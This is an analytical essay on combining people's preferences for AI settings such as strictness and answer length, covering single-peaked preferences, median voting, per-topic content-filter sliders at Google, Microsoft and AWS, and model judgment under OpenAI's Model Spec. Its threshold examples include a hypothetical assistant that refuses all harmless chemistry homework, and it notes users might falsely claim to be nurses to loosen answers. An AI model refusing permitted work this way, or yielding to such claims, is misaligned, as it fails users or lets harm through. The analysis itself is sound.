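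Choi and Smith (2017), in *Ordinal aggregation results via Karlin's variation diminishing property*, state this condition in terms of risk aversion. They show that a weighted sum of single-peaked curves has a single peak if the rising part of each curve is more risk averse than the falling part of any other. Risk aversion usually concerns money, but Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025), in *Comparative Risk Attitude and the Aggregation of Single-Crossing*, point out that the standard definition works for options of any kind. One person is more risk averse than another if the first chooses a sure thing over a gamble whenever the second would.

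Suppose that, on the topic where her ideal is 2, Ana can choose either level 5 every time or a coin flip between levels 2 and 8. If her loss is the squared distance from her ideal, level 5 gives a loss of 9 and the coin flip an average loss of 18, so she chooses level 5. If her loss is the square root of the distance, the losses are 1.73 and 1.22, so she chooses the coin flip. If she would choose the coin flip on both topics, level 5 can't be her best overall setting, whatever her mix of topics, because its total value is below the average of the totals at 2 and 8. Researchers could ask people to make this choice without having them rate anything.

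The condition holds most simply when, on every topic, each further step away from the ideal hurts more than the last. Every curve is then strictly concave, and the sum has one peak for any mix of topics. *Persuasion with Non-Linear Preferences* (Kolotilin, Corrao and Wolitzky, 2022) uses the same fact for a person who must act without knowing which of several situations is real. The probability of each situation plays the same role there as each topic's share of use does here.

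A loss that flattens out doesn't always produce a second peak, though. Hart (2017) proved in *Single-Peakedness and Strict Concavity* that every weighted average of smooth curves has a single peak exactly when a single stretching of the scale makes the curves for all topics strictly concave.

Answer length may have one best overall setting even when the ideal differs by topic. Suppose Ana wants 20 words for a quick fact and 500 for an explanation, and her loss is the square of the natural logarithm of the ratio between the length she gets and the length she wants. For a quick fact, going from 100 words to 200 adds 2.7 to her loss, but going from 400 to 500 adds only 1.4, so the loss flattens as the word count rises. On a scale where each doubling of length is one equal step, though, her loss is proportional to squared distance for both kinds of request. If she makes both kinds equally often,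 her average loss is 5.2 at 20 words, 2.6 at 100 and 5.2 at 500, so her preference has a single peak at 100 words.

### Which curve do people have?

If every topic follows the pattern that Coombs and Avrunin described, every curve is concave, which favors a single overall peak. For example, the earlier formula for answer length gave ideals of 161 words for an easy question and 483 for a harder, more valuable one. If Ana asks both equally often and has to choose one length, her preference has a single peak at about 310 words. That length leaves her worse off on both questions than a separate length for each would, but no other single length does better overall.

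Research on voting points the other way. In *The Structure of Utility in Spatial Models of Voting*, Carroll, Lewis and colleagues (2012) used voting records to estimate how much members of the US Congress minded policies far from their ideal. Their model could fit squared distance, a bell curve or a mixture of the two, and the result was very close to a bell curve for almost the whole history of Congress.

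In their example, a legislator wants no new fighter jets and must choose between buying 1,000 and buying 998. If dissatisfaction grows with the squared distance from the ideal, that difference matters about 17 times as much as the difference between 60 and 58. If preference follows a bell curve instead, the legislator hardly cares whether the number is 1,000 or 998. The bell curve seems more natural here, and a user who wanted two lines may likewise not care whether the assistant writes six pages or seven.

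We shouldn't rely on this too much. Legislators choose between bills under pressure from parties and voters, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that other assumptions about the randomness in their votes could lead to a different curve. They also cite experiments in which people judged the similarity of lights and sounds. When two were already far apart, moving them further apart changed the judgments little. If people like an option to the extent that it resembles their ideal, this pattern would also produce a bell curve. None of this research is about AI settings.

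Even with bell curves, a person's overall preference usually has two peaks only if their topics' ideal levels fall into groups that are far apart. Suppose Ana has four equally common topics with ideals of 2, 4, 6 and 8, and bell curves of width 1.5. Her average loss falls from 0.64 at level 2 to 0.53 at level 5 and then rises again. Her preference has one peak, at level 5, because that level is close to the ideals of the two middle topics.

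The office workers' settings also suggest fairly small gaps between topics. Their average ideal for empathy rose by 1.27 levels from coding to wellbeing. If one person's ideal moved by that much and they used the chatbot equally for both, bell-shaped preference curves would combine into two peaks only if each had a standard deviation below about 0.64 levels. Some individuals may have moved much further than the average.

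### Why strictness is a likely exception

For strictness, the loss should flatten at both extremes. Making an AI stricter can't cause more wrong refusals on a topic where it already refuses every request, and making it more lenient can't let through more harm on a topic where it already answers every request.

Suppose Ana chooses one threshold for an assistant that her family uses equally often for letters and chemistry homework. As in the earlier one-topic model, the AI gives each request a risk score and refuses those above the threshold. Requests for letters use ordinary words, so harmless ones score about 1, and harmful ones, such as a letter meant to cheat a neighbor, score about 3. Chemistry questions sound alarming, so harmless ones score about 7 and harmful ones about 9. Scores in each of the four groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. The loss on each topic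 is the share of harmless requests refused plus the share of harmful requests answered.

| Threshold | Loss on letters | Loss on chemistry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Ana's preference has a single peak on each topic but two peaks overall. At a threshold of 2, the AI handles letters almost perfectly but refuses all the chemistry homework. At 8, it handles chemistry almost perfectly but helps with every dishonest letter. A compromise of 5 is the worst of the three, because the AI refuses all the homework and also writes all the dishonest letters.

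These numbers are invented, and the result depends on the spread of the scores. If the spread were larger than about 2.9, the valley would disappear and the preference would have a single peak at 5. But the score would then be of little use. Even with the best threshold for letters alone, the AI would misjudge about 37% of the harmless requests and 37% of the harmful ones. A better score makes the two peaks sharper as long as the topics stay far apart. Adding a third topic wouldn't necessarily fill the valley either. If its harmless requests scored about 4 and its harmful ones about 6, with the same small spread, Ana's preference would have a third peak at 5.

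### One scale of harm

A defender of the single setting could reply that the score is flawed. It gives a dishonest letter a 3 and innocent chemistry homework a 7, so it mostly measures how alarming the subject sounds. If we add 3 to every score for letters and subtract 3 from every score for chemistry, harmless requests score about 4 and harmful ones about 6 on both topics. A threshold of 5 then gives a loss of 0.05 on each topic, and Ana has the same ideal setting for both.

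The same reply works more generally if the score measures expected harm, the chance of harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a chemistry question has a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to an injury that Ana counts as 100,000 units of harm, and a letter has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a loss of 100 units. Both have an expected harm of 10 units. If each answer is worth 8 units to her, she should want the AI to refuse both. If she wanted it to refuse only one, she would be treating the same expected harm differently depending on the subject. So if answers are worth about the same on every topic, someone with consistent trade-offs would want a single threshold everywhere.

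That person would still appear to want different strictness on different topics. If more chemistry questions than letters are above her threshold, she will endorse more refusals in chemistry. A survey that asks about topics by name will record a difference, even though her threshold is the same for both.

The reply also applies to hedging and asking permission. A single cutoff or rule can produce more hedges or questions on some topics than on others.

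But it doesn't explain all topic dependence, because answers are worth more on some topics than on others. If advice about a medicine is worth 30 units to the user and a limerick is worth 2, Ana should accept much more expected harm from the medical advice, so the AI would also have to subtract the benefit. Whitfill and Slocum used money as a common scale for benefits, because a five-dollar improvement on one prompt is worth five one-dollar improvements on others. They find it implausible that people value a given response equally whatever the prompt.

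Some objections also aren't about harm in the ordinary sense. A person may think an AI should refuse to insult the national flag even if nobody is worse off. We could count the insult itself as a harm, but if we can define harms that freely, a common scale would fit any set of preferences and so wouldn't explain them. For warmth and humor, it isn't obvious what the common scale would be. One candidate is the amount of comfort relative to the user's distress, but that wouldn't explain why people want more jokes in a game than in customer service.

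I can only guess whether a common scale of harm and benefit explains why a person's ideal level differs by topic, but the data to test this are not hard to collect. Researchers could show people requests on several topics and ask how likely and how serious the harm from each would be, how useful an answer would be, and whether the AI should refuse. If a person wants the AI to start refusing at the same balance of harm and benefit on every topic, the common scale explains all of that person's topic dependence. If the cutoff still differs between topics such as medicine and politics, the person's ideal level does differ by topic, even on the common scale.

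### The peak moves with use

Ana's best overall setting can change even when her tastes don't, because the weights in the sum are shares of use. The table uses the earlier two topics, with ideals of 2 and 8, and varies the second topic's share of her use.

| Share of use with ideal 8 | Squared distance | Distance | Square root or bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6 | 2 | 2 |
| 40% | 4.4 | 2 | 2 |
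| 50% | 5 | anything from 2 to 8 | 2 or 8 |
| 60% | 5.6 | 8 | 8 |
| 90% | 7.4 | 8 | 8 |

With squared distance, the best level is the average of her ideals, weighted by use, so it moves gradually as her use changes. With plain distance, it is the weighted median. In the last column, a small change in use around 50% moves her favorite level from one end of the range to the other. Someone watching her slider might think she had changed her mind completely, when she had only started a new project.

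The less common topic can also keep its peak even when it makes up a small share of her use. With bell curves of width 1.5, that peak disappears only when the topic falls below about 1.4% of her use.

These movements are a clue to the shape of a person's preference. In *Quasi‑Concavity, Convexity of Optimal Actions, and the Local Single‑Crossing Property*, Chen (2026) considers cases in which every level is the single best one for some mix of topics. Chen proves that if two levels never tie for best with a worse level between them, there is no valley under any mix. So if Ana's favorite passes through each level in turn as her use shifts, she has one peak throughout. A leap can suggest a valley but doesn't prove there is one, because with plain distance her favorite also leaps from 2 to 8 without any valley. In real records, a leap may just mean that she seldom touches the slider.

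The best overall setting depends on how much each topic matters as well as how often it comes up. In an example from Whitfill and Slocum, one model gives better answers to two prompts out of three, but each improvement is worth only 0.2, while the other model avoids a medical error worth 100. Similarly, if a topic makes up a tenth of Ana's requests but each of those requests matters ten times as much as any other, that topic counts slightly more than all the rest combined. A developer who knows only how often she raises each topic could misjudge her best overall setting.

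The setting can also change what people use the AI for. If Ana's family assistant has a threshold of 2, it refuses all the chemistry homework, and her children will soon take their questions elsewhere. Suppose letters then make up 95% of the requests. Weighted by this new mix, the average loss is 0.09 at a threshold of 2 and 0.95 at a threshold of 8, although the two were equally good when the family started. To avoid this, a developer would have to weight topics by what people would ask if the AI were willing to answer.

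## What changes for a shared AI if some people's preferences have two peaks?

The median rule removes the incentive to lie about preferences only if every member of the group has a single peak. One person with two peaks can be enough to give someone a reason to lie, or to leave the group with no level that beats every other level in a majority vote.

### One person who dislikes the middle

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla share an assistant and must choose one strictness level from 1 to 9. Their ideal levels are 1, 5 and 9, so the median rule gives 5. But Carla uses the assistant for two very different topics, and her preference for a single overall setting has two peaks. She likes 9 best, but would rather have 1 than 5. If she reports 1 as her ideal, the three reports are 1, 1 and 5, and the median falls to 1, so she gains by misreporting her preference.

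Even if Carla honestly reports 9, the median can be a poor choice for the group. Level 5 now loses a majority vote to level 1, because she and Ana both prefer 1. Her report doesn't show this, since a person with two peaks may prefer the farther of two levels on the same side of their favorite.

Voting on pairs of levels may not help either. Call the three levels low, medium and high, and suppose Ben prefers high to low.

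| Person | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Low | Medium | High |
| Ben | Medium | High | Low |
| Carla | High | Low | Medium |

Low beats medium with votes from Ana and Carla, medium beats high with votes from Ana and Ben, and high beats low with votes from Ben and Carla. Whichever level the group adopts, two of the three people prefer the same alternative. If they vote on two levels and then compare the winner with the third, the level left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the order chooses the result. Only Carla's preferences have two peaks. If she instead ranked high first, medium second and low third, medium would beat both of the other levels.

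In a large group, one such person matters only if the rest are almost evenly divided. If 50 people rank the levels like Ana, 50 like Ben and one like Carla, the cycle remains. If 60 of the 101 rank them like Ana, low wins.

Changing the median by lying also becomes harder as the group grows. Suppose 40 of 101 people report 1, 21 report 5 and 40 report 9. The median is 5, and a person at 9 who prefers 1 to 5 can't change it alone. Eleven such people would all have to report 1 to bring the median down to 1. Lying is a bigger risk in a family or a small panel of raters than among ChatGPT's users, unless many of those users coordinate. But even in a large group, the median can lose an honest vote. If those eleven people voted for the level they prefer, level 1 would beat level 5 by 51 to 50.

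### Joining the ends of the scale

People who like both ends of a scale better than the middle still have orderly preferences, so a weaker condition than a single peak might be enough. *Preferences Single-Peaked on a Circle* (Peters and Lackner, 2020) studies one such condition, in which the ends of the scale are joined to make a circle. A ranking fits if we can cut the circle somewhere and get a line on which the ranking has a single peak, and each person's cut may be in a different place.

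Suppose Carla ranks five levels 5, 1, 4, 2, 3, from best to worst. If we cut the circle between 2 and 3, we get the line 3, 4, 5, 1, 2. Her preference peaks at 5 and falls steadily on both sides.

The circle allows 40 of the 120 possible rankings of five levels, while the line allows 16. With three levels, the circle allows all six rankings, including those that produce the cycle above, so the condition rules out nothing for a control with only low, medium and high.

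Adding levels doesn't restore what the group has lost. Peters and Lackner show that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem still holds on a circle, as it does when people can have any ranking. It holds even if every ranking runs around the circle in one direction from the person's favorite, which allows only ten rankings of five levels. They also prove that any pattern of majority results can occur. With five levels, any rule that always adopts a Condorcet winner when there is one will sometimes give a voter a better result for not voting.

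The circle also doesn't fit some people with two peaks. In the earlier example of a family assistant used for letters and chemistry homework, both peaks were inside the scale and both ends were bad, so joining the ends still leaves two separate peaks.

When preferences fit a circle, the main advantage that remains is fast calculation. A computer can quickly check whether a group's rankings fit a circle and apply several rules that choose a small set of options instead of one. A developer could use such a rule to decide which presets to offer. For example, the Chamberlin–Courant rule scores each person's favorite option in each possible set and picks the set with the highest total.

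A menu of any two of the three levels gives two of Ana, Ben and Carla their first choice and the other person their second, whereas any single level leaves one of them with their last choice. Menus work for answer length or warmth, where each user can pick a preset without affecting anyone else. They work less well for strictness, because a harmful user would pick the most lenient preset.

### One median for each topic

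Carla's second peak appeared because one setting had to serve two topics. Members could instead choose a separate level for each topic, say fiction and medicine, and the group could use the median for each.

| Person | Ideal for fiction | Ideal for medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 5 | 5 |
| Carla | 1 | 9 |
| Median | 1 | 5 |

Carla no longer has a reason to lie. She gets her ideal level for fiction, and for medicine she could only move the median down, away from 9. She and Ana do better on fiction than they would with a level of 5 for everything, and Ben does worse.

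Taking the median on each topic is strategyproof if each person's preferences are separable and have a single peak on each topic. Carla's report about medicine changes only the level for medicine, and how much she likes that level doesn't depend on the level for fiction. The argument for a single scale therefore applies to each topic. *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity and Phantom Voters* (Border and Jordan, 1983) and *Generalized Median Voter Schemes and Committees* (Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti, 1993) extend the median rule to several dimensions.

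The protection against lying holds when one person acts alone, but not when people trade favors. Suppose Ana's and Ben's losses on each topic are the squared distance from their ideal. The medians give each of them a total loss of 16. If Ana reports 2 for fiction and Ben reports 4 for medicine, those become the new medians and each of their losses falls to 10, while Carla is worse off on both topics. Ana and Ben could get the same result without lying if the group voted on both topics as a package. The medians would win honest votes on each topic separately, but the package of 2 and 4 beats the package of 1 and 5 by two votes to one.

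### When two topics should match

Some people care how the level of one setting compares with the level of another. Suppose Ana wants an AI to be equally strict about jokes at the expense of two rival political parties. Her ideal is 5 for both, but she would rather have 2 for both than 2 for one and 5 for the other. Two other people also report their ideal levels. Both report 2 for the first party, but for the second, one reports 2 and the other reports 8. If Ana reports 5 for both parties, the medians are 2 for the first and 5 for the second. If she instead reports 2 for the second party, both medians are 2, which she prefers.

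Ana's preferences are not separable. For any fixed level on the first party, her preference about the second may still have a single peak, but that peak moves when the first level changes. Border and Jordan studied preferences in which the loss is quadratic. They found that if these preferences are allowed to be non-separable, any strategyproof rule that respects unanimous wishes must have a dictator.

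A developer could avoid the problem by treating the two parties as one topic. Another way is to ask different questions. Suppose Ana's loss is

(x − 5)² + (y − 5)² + k(x − y)²,

where x and y are the two levels and k measures how much a mismatch bothers her. If m is the average of the two levels and d is the gap between them, this equals

2(m − 5)² + (k + ½)d².

Here the average m and the gap d don't interact, so Ana's preferences about them are separable. The group could take the median of each, and Ana would have no reason to lie. But the new questions don't suit someone who cares more about jokes on one party than on the other and doesn't mind a mismatch, because that person's preferences are separable in x and y but not in m and d.

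### Safety controls by category

Several companies already let developers, but not ordinary users, set strictness separately for different kinds of content. Google's *Safety settings* describes sliders for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and attempts to get around the filters. A video game developer, for instance, might loosen the dangerous content setting for the game's dialogue. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* covers violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a similar system.

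| Provider | Categories | Levels for each category | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 | Off, block few, block some, block most | Off for recent models |
| Microsoft | 4, set separately for requests and answers | Block high; medium and high; or low, medium and high | Block medium and high |
| AWS | 6 | None, low, medium, high | Not listed |

Developers can't loosen everything. Google always blocks some content, such as anything that endangers children, and Microsoft requires approval to turn its filters off.

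These settings are per-topic, but one developer picks the levels for everyone who uses an app, without a vote. The settings also control only part of the AI's strictness. Google's *Safety and content filters* explains that the filters block harmful output but don't directly influence how the model behaves. If the model itself refuses a request, turning the filter off won't produce an answer.

The labels could confuse anyone who had to vote on them. At AWS, "low" is the most lenient filter that still blocks anything, while at Microsoft a "low" threshold blocks the most. If some people read the scale backwards, the median of reported levels means little.

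### Too many settings, and topics that overlap

Separate settings for each topic add up quickly. The five sliders and seven tasks in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study would make 35 settings, and most people would probably leave most of them alone. If a company counts an untouched slider as a vote for the default, the default wins wherever most people didn't touch the slider. If it ignores untouched sliders, the few people who adjust them decide for everyone, and on a rare topic those few may be a handful of users who have organized.

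People may also disagree about where one topic ends and the next begins. Microsoft lists "bullying and intimidation" under both violence and self-harm. In an AWS example, the system classifies one statement as hate with high confidence, violence with medium confidence and insults with low confidence. If a developer turns off the violence filter but leaves the hate filter on at any strength, the system will still block this statement.

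Such overlaps can make a person's preferences about the controls non-separable even when their preferences about the topics are separable. Carla may have separate views about hate and violence, but whether loosening the violence filter makes any difference to her can depend on how strict the hate filter is.

A single category can also contain requests that people want the AI to treat very differently. Microsoft's medium level for violence includes both historical references to the Holocaust that don't endorse it and instructions for attacking someone. A history teacher can't use this slider to allow the first and block the second. The low level for self-harm includes people describing their own experiences and seeking professional help, as well as instructions for drastic weight loss. So a person's preference about one category can have two peaks for the same reason that a preference about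 one overall setting can.

Part of the trouble is that the sliders in Google's AI Studio filter content by how likely it is to be unsafe, not by how severe the harm would be. "The robot punched me" may get a higher score than "The robot slashed me up," although the second describes something worse. Google says its cloud service uses both measures by default and blocks content if either one reaches the threshold. But Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* notes that a medical or historical discussion of violence can have a low probability of harm and a high severity. A filter set to block only high scores would block that discussion and allow content with medium scores on both measures, even if the content it allowed had the greater expected harm.

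Narrower categories would help the history teacher, but they would also add more sliders and more borders to argue about.

### Leaving the level to the model

A company could also have the model choose a level for each request instead of setting fixed levels. OpenAI moved in this direction in October 2026, when it reorganized its Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models should use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. The company dropped most of its detailed guidance on style and now wants style to adapt to what people prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

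If the model chose the right level for each request, Carla's two peaks would no longer matter. It could be lenient about her fiction and strict about her medical questions without her having to set either level, and it could distinguish a lesson on the Holocaust from instructions for an attack. People would only need to have an ideal level for each request, not for a whole topic or for all requests.

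OpenAI limits what the model can infer from context. Hints in a conversation can override the weakest defaults, but only an explicit instruction can override stronger ones, Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. Objectivity is one of the stronger defaults. Users can ask the model to take a particular perspective, but Newsroom America reports that the model should not adopt one just because it thinks they want to hear it. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits where people need protection.

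Relying on the model's judgment also has risks. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines people's ability to choose for themselves. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may say they might regret it, but it should not treat that prediction as the user's decision.

The model may also guess wrong. In the MemPABench test, the best memory system rarely identified both levels when a simulated user wanted different things at work and at home. Constantin reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. People probably also disagree most about the right level in those cases.

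Lying can also become worthwhile again. If a model is less strict with people who say they are nurses, anyone who wants a less strict answer has a reason to claim to be one. Taking the median on each topic gives people no reason to lie if their preferences are separable and have a single peak on each topic, but there is no comparable guarantee when a model uses its own judgment.

Judgment also doesn't settle disagreements between users. To decide whether to answer a risky question, the model must weigh the benefit to the user against the danger to others, and Ana and Carla may want different weights. According to Constantin, OpenAI is asking the public where they disagree with the balance in the new Spec. The weight on harm runs from low to high, and the same scale applies to every topic. If a common scale of harm and benefit explains why people want different strictness on different topics,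 each person might have a single ideal weight even though their preference over strictness has two peaks. A company could then adopt the median weight and have the model apply it to each request. Nobody has tested whether people's preferences about that weight have a single peak.
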